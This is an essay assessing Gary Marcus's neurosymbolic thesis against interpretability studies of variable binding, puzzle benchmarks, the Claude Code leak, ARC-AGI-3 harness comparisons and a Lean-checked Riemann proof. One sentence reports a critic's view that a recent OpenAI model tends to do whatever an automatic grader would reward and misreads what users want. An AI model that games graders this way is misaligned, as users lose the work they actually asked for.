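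Browning and LeCun acknowledged that the models of 2022 were unreliable with symbols. The image generator DALL-E, when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. This is a failure of variable binding, because the model attached the right properties to the wrong things. Browning and LeCun called such failures hurdles, and pointed out that critics had mistaken hurdles for walls several times since the 1960s.

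Marcus replied that past progress is a poor guide to future progress, and that networks had consistent trouble with reasoning and with combining parts into wholes. One of his examples was Google's Minerva, a model trained for mathematics that still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. He also argued that learning its symbols doesn't change what kind of system something is, writing that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid." He added that he had never ruled out learning, and had written in 2001 only that the evidence was consistent with innate symbols.

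The second reply is correct, but it gives up more than Marcus admits. Two claims are easy to confuse here:

- **The strong claim:** designers must add symbol manipulation to neural networks to get robust AI.
- **The weak claim:** any robust AI will contain symbol manipulation, whether its designers put it there or it developed during training.

Only the strong claim implies that engineers should do anything differently. If only the weak claim is true, a company could train an ordinary network on more and better data, and the network would develop the symbols itself. Marcus defends the weak claim in his remark about learned hybrids, but his advice to build hybrids depends on the strong one, or at least on evidence that hand-built symbols work better.

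Marcus sorted systems into those that have symbol manipulation built in, those that lack it but can acquire it with the right training, and those that cannot fully acquire it even with adequate training. In 2022 he put current deep learning in the last group.

### The mapping test

Telling which group a network belongs to requires looking inside it, because its answers alone are not enough. Marcus had proposed such a test in 2020, which was to search successful networks for parts that act as variables, bindings and operations. He warned that the correspondence between network parts and these symbolic elements might be as hard to discover as the one between chemistry and physics, but bet that every robust system would turn out to have some mechanism for binding variables and operating on them.

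The test is fair to the weak claim but can't support the strong one, because a network that passed without any help from its designers would be a counterexample to the strong claim. Marcus also made his bet in reply to Bengio's, and the two bets are hard to tell apart, since both men could say they had won if a network learned an approximate kind of variable binding.

Researchers can now apply the test to large language models, which they could not do in 2020. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each token, updating it in a series of layers. Within each layer, components called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. Researchers can run the model on two prompts, copy one head's output from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer changes. If it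 does, they have learned something about what information that head carries.

### The infants' task in a language model

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues used this method on Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. They tested it with the ABA and ABB patterns that Marcus had played to infants. Each prompt had two complete examples made of randomly chosen tokens, followed by a third missing its last token. The model completed 95% of the prompts correctly.

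Their main test is ingenious, and easiest to follow with the infants' syllables. Take these two prompts:

- "ga ti ga", "li na li", "wo fe …" (ABA, so the answer is "wo")
- "ti ga ga", "na li li", "fe wo …" (ABB, so the answer is again "wo")

The answer to both prompts is "wo", but it is the value of A in the first and B in the second. If a head carries only the token "wo", copying its output from the second run into the first should change nothing. If it carries the variable B, the model should look up B in the first prompt and answer "fe", which is wrong for both prompts.

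Yang and colleagues found heads that had the second effect and identified a three-stage process. Heads in the early layers identify matching tokens and label each one with its role in the pattern. Heads in the middle layers predict the next label, and heads in the later layers find the token that goes with that label. When the researchers disabled the most important heads of any of the three types, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when nearly all the heads were disabled.

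These stages correspond well, though not exactly, to variables, an operation over them, and the retrieval of a bound value. The labels still carried some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues concluded that their results support the older view that abstract reasoning needs symbols of some kind, but are evidence against the need for those symbols to be innate.

### How a network learns to bind

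Llama3 was already trained, so this experiment could not show how the mechanism arose. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer from scratch to read a 17-line program and give the value of one variable, and they watched it learn. A program might contain the lines k = 2, j = k and w = j among many irrelevant ones. To find the value of w, the transformer had to follow the chain from w to j to k, which is 2.

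At first the model only learned to answer with a number, and got about 12% right. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% when it learned to pick the number in the first or second line, which often worked because long chains tended to start there. Much later it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy rose above 99.9%.

To check this, the researchers changed the number at the start of a chain and copied the network's internal state, one token at a time, from the altered run into the original. They could see the number pass from line to line along the chain, with particular heads responsible for particular steps. The network was using its lists of numbers as a memory for storing and retrieving values, although nobody had designed them for binding variables. But it kept its old shortcut, and usually sent the answer straight to the output when it was in the first line of a program with a longer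 chain. The test programs also came from the same generator as the training programs, with chains of one to four steps, so the 99.9% figure doesn't show how well the network would handle a chain of ten.

The best evidence on the strong claim comes from *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, November 2026). Li and Webb trained networks on the ABA and ABB patterns, varying both the data and the design. They averaged a network's internal state over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts, and took the difference as its representation of the rule. They then added this difference to the network's state on a new prompt and measured the "flip rate", which is how often the network switched to the answer the other rule would give. A high flip rate means the network represents the rule separately from the tokens.

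| What Li and Webb varied | Less diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary, with two rules | 100 tokens | 5% | 500 tokens | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules | 5% | 10 rules | 95% |

Changing the network's design made much less difference. Li and Webb altered three features of the transformer that seemed useful for symbols, one at a time, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. They then replaced the transformer with a multilayer perceptron, which has no attention and is the kind of network that failed to copy Marcus's digits. It reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer to master the task.

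They also gave the perceptron a test very like Marcus's. In training, some tokens appeared only as A and others only as B, and in the test the two groups swapped roles. With 100 tokens, the perceptron did worse as they restricted more of the vocabulary in this way. With 10,000 tokens it made no mistakes, even when every token had appeared in only one role in training. It had generalised beyond its training distribution, which Marcus's network had failed to do when given a final 1.

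Li and Webb conclude that diverse data matters and architecture does not. That goes slightly too far, because their perceptron had an advantage over Marcus's. It represented each token with the same 64 learned numbers at every position and reused them to choose its answer, so what it learned about a token as A was available when the token appeared as B. Marcus's network had separate units for each digit position and could not share what it learned between them. But this sharing is a prior of the size that Bengio was happy with, and it contains no symbols, rules or concepts.

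The flip rate also measures less than the three-stage analysis of Llama3. It shows that the perceptron represents which rule applies, but Li and Webb say they still don't know how it carries out the rule. Even their transformers reproduced only the first of Llama3's three stages, and applied the rule in a different way. These results are less independent than they look, because Taylor Webb is also an author of the Llama3 study and of *Whither symbols*. However, Wu and colleagues found much the same with another task.

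### What learned binding does to the two claims

The evidence so far supports Marcus's weak claim. He bet that successful networks would contain a mechanism for variable binding, and researchers have found one in a large language model and watched another develop. These findings weaken Hinton's comparison to the aether, which nobody ever found. However, Li and Webb's networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens did well on ordinary test questions with a flip rate of only 5%, so a network can succeed on familiar material without much sign of symbols. Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie between networks that implement traditional symbols and networks that do away with them. They say that deciding when one system implements another needs philosophical work as well as better tools.

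The strong claim has held up much worse. Marcus wanted to add symbols because he thought ordinary training would not reliably produce them, but in these experiments it did, given enough varied examples. He had put the networks in his third group, but at least for simple patterns and chains of assignments, they belong in his second, the systems that can acquire symbol manipulation.

Marcus could answer that the acquired version isn't good enough. Llama3 got one in twenty of these very simple patterns wrong, and a few lines of ordinary code would get them all right. That is a sensible reason to give a network a calculator or a Python interpreter when mistakes have serious consequences. But this argument is about error rates, which can fall with better training, whereas Marcus had argued that networks of this kind were the wrong tool for the job.

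## What AI systems up to 2026 show about the argument

Marcus has also made predictions about the systems that AI companies build. He made his most famous one in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which Nautilus published in 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out.

### The wall

The title is much bolder than the text, where Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". In 2020, OpenAI researchers had found that language models get steadily better at predicting words as they train on more data. Marcus replied that predicting words is not comprehension, and that the trend was only an observation, like Moore's law, and might not last. He also cited research at DeepMind and elsewhere in which scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

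Marcus did not predict that progress would stop, and he named no score or date that would prove him wrong. In much of the essay he argues for hybrids, and his main example is a 2021 contest in which programs played the dungeon game NetHack. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by a score of 3 to 1. Marcus suspected that the symbolic program won because the game generates a new dungeon every time, so a player cannot memorise it.

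Marcus's doubts about deep learning's ability to reason have held up poorly. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that its September 2026 model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. As an example of poor common sense, Marcus cited GPT-3, which wrote that someone who drank cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it was "now dead". The best models now get nearly everything right on a single try on Humanity's First Exam, a test of easy questions that Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026.

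Marcus's doubts about trustworthiness have held up better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that OpenAI's November model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted, and that it tends to do whatever an automatic grader would reward.

Marcus now describes the essay more narrowly. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he wrote that his target was scaling "as it was then defined", meaning more data and computing power for the initial training. That claim is defensible, since OpenAI also credits reinforcement learning for Astra. But reinforcement learning applied to a neural network is still deep learning, which Marcus had said was hitting a wall.

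### Models without tools

Researchers have to take away a network's tools to find out what it can do by itself. A team at Apple did this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), using the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and can rest disks on a third peg. A larger disk may never go on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so four disks take 15 moves and eight take 255.

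According to Marcus, the models did well with a few disks but failed with more, such as eight. He called the paper "a knockout blow for LLMs" and concluded that LLMs were no substitute for conventional algorithms. He later reported in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that a widely shared rebuttal was an error-ridden joke generated by AI, and he thought the other replies were weak too.

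However, there is good reason to doubt Marcus's interpretation of the breakdown, because small random errors would cause a sudden collapse even in a model that had learned the rule. Suppose a model has learned the rule but gets each move wrong 1% of the time. It will solve the four-disk puzzle, which takes 15 moves, 86% of the time (0.99¹⁵) and the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, only 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁵). Marcus could fairly answer that a conventional program wouldn't make these errors.

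Another research group replied to Apple by letting models such as OpenAI's o3 (2025) write and run code, and got much better results. Marcus takes this as support for hybrids. But the network wrote the program, and a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks contains the general rule. The puzzle is a standard programming exercise, however, so the network may have remembered the solution.

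A 2026 Tufts University study by Timothy Duggan and colleagues looks like better evidence for Marcus. They gave a block version of the puzzle to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. They compared these models with a hybrid in which a neural network handled perception and a symbolic planner chose the moves.

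| System | Three blocks | Four blocks (not seen in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 95% | 78% |
| Best neural model | 34% | 0% |

The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. Marcus says the neural models worked "fine" on the small version, but 34% is a low success rate, which makes their failure on the larger version less informative. If the usual rules apply, three blocks take seven moves and four take 15. A robot that finishes 34% of seven-move puzzles gets each move right about 86% of the time, so it would finish only about 10% of 15-move puzzles even if it generalised perfectly. By the same calculation, the hybrid should have finished 90%, so it lost some accuracy too.

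The difference on three blocks is still large. But Marcus notes that the hybrid was purpose-built and says he would prefer a general system that could work out what each task requires. The study shows that a planner designed for a puzzle beats a network that has to learn the puzzle from examples, which few of Marcus's critics would deny.

### Models with tools

Marcus's case is stronger for models that can use symbolic tools. In 2025 he pointed out that o3 could write Python code and have a conventional interpreter run it. Without this tool, ChatGPT had got a crossword grid wrong, reporting the word "REACT" where the letters were "RCRCT". With code, o3 could build grids faster than he could. He was even more pleased by a chart that xAI presented at the launch of its model Grok 4. It showed that on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the gains from more training were levelling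 off, while adding tools raised the score sharply.

Marcus wrote that coding agents "inevitably fall apart" on more complex tasks that require reasoning. Less than a year later, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he said that advance was a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code.

On 31 March 2026 a packaging mistake made Claude Code's source code public, about 500,000 lines according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*. Marcus singled out print.ts, which he called a 3,167-line "kernel" at the program's centre. He described it as largely one big IF-THEN conditional, with 486 branch points, that the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised at once. He thought Anthropic had written it this way because the company couldn't trust a language model to match patterns reliably. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because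 of scaling.

Programmers who examined the code describe the file differently. *The Snake That Ate Itself* cites the same figures as an example of bad engineering. It quotes a programmer who lists what the 3,167 lines do, including running the agent, handling keyboard interruptions, enforcing rate limits, logging in to Amazon's cloud and loading plugins. The programmer thought the function should have been eight to ten modules. The file's name also matches Claude Code's "print" option, which Anthropic documents as a way to run the program non-interactively.

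*Claude Code Exposed*, a more detailed technical account, identifies the core of the program as a 1,729-line loop in another file, query.ts. On each pass, the loop shortens the conversation if necessary, sends it to the model, runs any tool calls in the reply, and adds the results to the conversation. It normally ends when a reply contains no tool calls. The network therefore chooses which files to read and what to change in them, and the loop carries out those choices.

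Marcus is right that Claude Code contains a great deal of conventional code, but he picked a poor example. Most of the jobs in that inventory are administrative, and none involves reasoning about the user's problem. A better example would have been the tests that the model can run on its own work. A user can set a rule that Claude may not finish until the tests pass, so that a symbolic procedure catches the network's mistakes.

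The leaked code also can't show that Claude Code is better *because* of its symbolic parts. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, compares it with OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code makes the model work through fixed phases of research, synthesis, implementation and verification, while Codex originally let the model organise the work. Both do well on realistic tests, so the fixed phases don't seem to be essential. But Codex has since added more structure, which gives Marcus's argument some support.

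### Is everything neurosymbolic?

The obvious objection is that these claims make Marcus's thesis too easy to satisfy. All conventional software manipulates symbols, and every language model needs some software around it. Marcus counts GPT-2 as a pure language model but thinks GPT-4 probably wasn't one, because he suspects that its safeguards included some symbolic filters. If a filter is enough to make a system a hybrid, then every commercial chatbot supports his thesis, and engineers can learn nothing from the advice to build hybrids.

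Marcus replies that the definition is standard and that his opponents used to reject such systems. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who wrote that combining a language model with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic, as AlphaGo was. He also recalls that in 2018 Geoffrey Hinton compared hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. Hinton said that recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside", whereas a language model combined with a Python interpreter does have a program inside.

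This is a fair reply to Hinton, who was wrong about the usefulness of hybrids. But it doesn't justify the broad definition, because Hinton's mistake doesn't show which symbolic parts matter. It would be more useful to ask what the symbolic part does. A Python interpreter that calculates an answer does some of the reasoning, as does a test that rejects a wrong one, but code that logs the user in does not. Marcus seems to accept something like this, since he also wrote that robust AI will need far more integration than adding an interpreter to a language model provides.

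### One model, two harnesses

Claude Code's success could come from its model or its harness, the software around the model. To separate their effects, we need to change one while holding the other fixed. The best available comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with a human. Like NetHack's dungeons, the games are meant to be unfamiliar, so they test the ability to handle new situations, which Marcus thought deep learning lacked.

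OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to Mowshowitz, and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The adapted harness adds no interpreter, planner or rules, so the higher score did not come from adding symbolic components to the network.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. The adapted harness adds memory by keeping the reasoning and replacing an overlong record with a summary. The table gives the best scores for OpenAI's models, all released in 2026.

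| Model and set of games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, record summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, semi-private | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness matters, but newer models raised the score from 0.4% to 70.3% in the standard harness, with no change to the software. This is a problem for Marcus's claim that symbolic additions now do more than better networks. The memory could lend his view some support, since he argued in *The Algebraic Mind* that a mind needs a store it can rewrite quickly. But this store mostly holds the network's own reasoning, and there is no database of objects.

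Other entrants added a symbolic tool. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a competition in which a small open-source model that wrote and ran Python code won first place. Astra also built maze solvers and planners when researchers gave it a place to run code. So tools may help, especially with smaller models, but Astra could finish the games without them.

### Astra's notes

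The standard harness lets a model write notes and carry them forward. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a compact notation that Astra made up for its notes as it played. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which means that at turn 5 the player is at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Other notes list the lengths of mechanisms or a sequence of planned changes to them. With the adapted harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels.

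In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product creates and manipulates symbolic models of the world. The notes are close to the cognitive models he had asked for in 2020, and they are the best evidence so far that AI needs such models.

But Astra seems to have produced the notes without symbolic help. The harness supplied a place to write, and the model selected what to keep. Nobody gave it the notation or a module for tracking objects. This supports the weak claim that successful systems will contain symbol manipulation, but counts against the strong claim that designers have to add it.

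Marcus might answer that symbolic systems helped earlier, during training. He believes that most modern models learn partly from data generated by systems of symbolic rules, although companies disclose very little about this. He made the same argument in 1999 about Seidenberg and Elman's rule-following teacher, and it has the same weakness now, since the teacher is gone once training ends.

His more important reservation is that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems in open-ended, real-world tasks. ARC Prize also warns that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals. Astra's performance is therefore much stronger evidence against the complaint about novelty than against the one about open-endedness.

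### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics, concerns the zeros of a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean community certified it the next day, using several independently written checkers.

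Two days after the release, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, but warned against crediting it to AI alone. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and Marcus thinks current AI couldn't have found the proof without him. Alpöge and Claude also relied on Lean and its library, mathlib, which holds more than two million lines of formal mathematics written by hundreds or perhaps thousands of people; medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compared the achievement to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else.

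He is probably right about Alpöge's importance to this proof. But new mathematics does not always require expert guidance. In October OpenAI had released hundreds of results at once, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres summarises. Torres gives the total as 377, while Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, counts 706. Even the lower figure makes it hard to argue that the networks work only under a mathematician's guidance.

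Lean, a proof checker, accepts or rejects a proposed argument. It can also fill in some routine steps, but it can't identify which ideas from number theory might be useful. Those ideas came from Claude and Alpöge, and one number theorist said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The comparison with Deep Blue is therefore misleading, because Deep Blue's symbolic search chose its moves, whereas the symbolic part here mainly checked steps that the network and a mathematician had proposed.

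Still, without Lean's checker nobody would have had good reason to believe the result, because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and a single undetected error could have made them worthless. Mathlib also supplied definitions and theorems for the proof to build on, and a formal statement of the hypothesis, so the checkers could confirm that Claude had proved what it was meant to prove. Mathlib's contents are the sort of explicit, reusable knowledge that Marcus has always wanted machines to have.

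So the proof is a much more interesting hybrid than Claude Code's login routines. It supports Marcus's view that networks need symbolic systems when a mistake would be fatal, but not his older view that networks are poor at abstract reasoning. The network did a large share of the reasoning, which the checker could not have done.

Marcus's best point is that few other fields have a checker like Lean, so success in mathematics may not carry over to them. But models can find mistakes in ordinary prose too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of different AI models.
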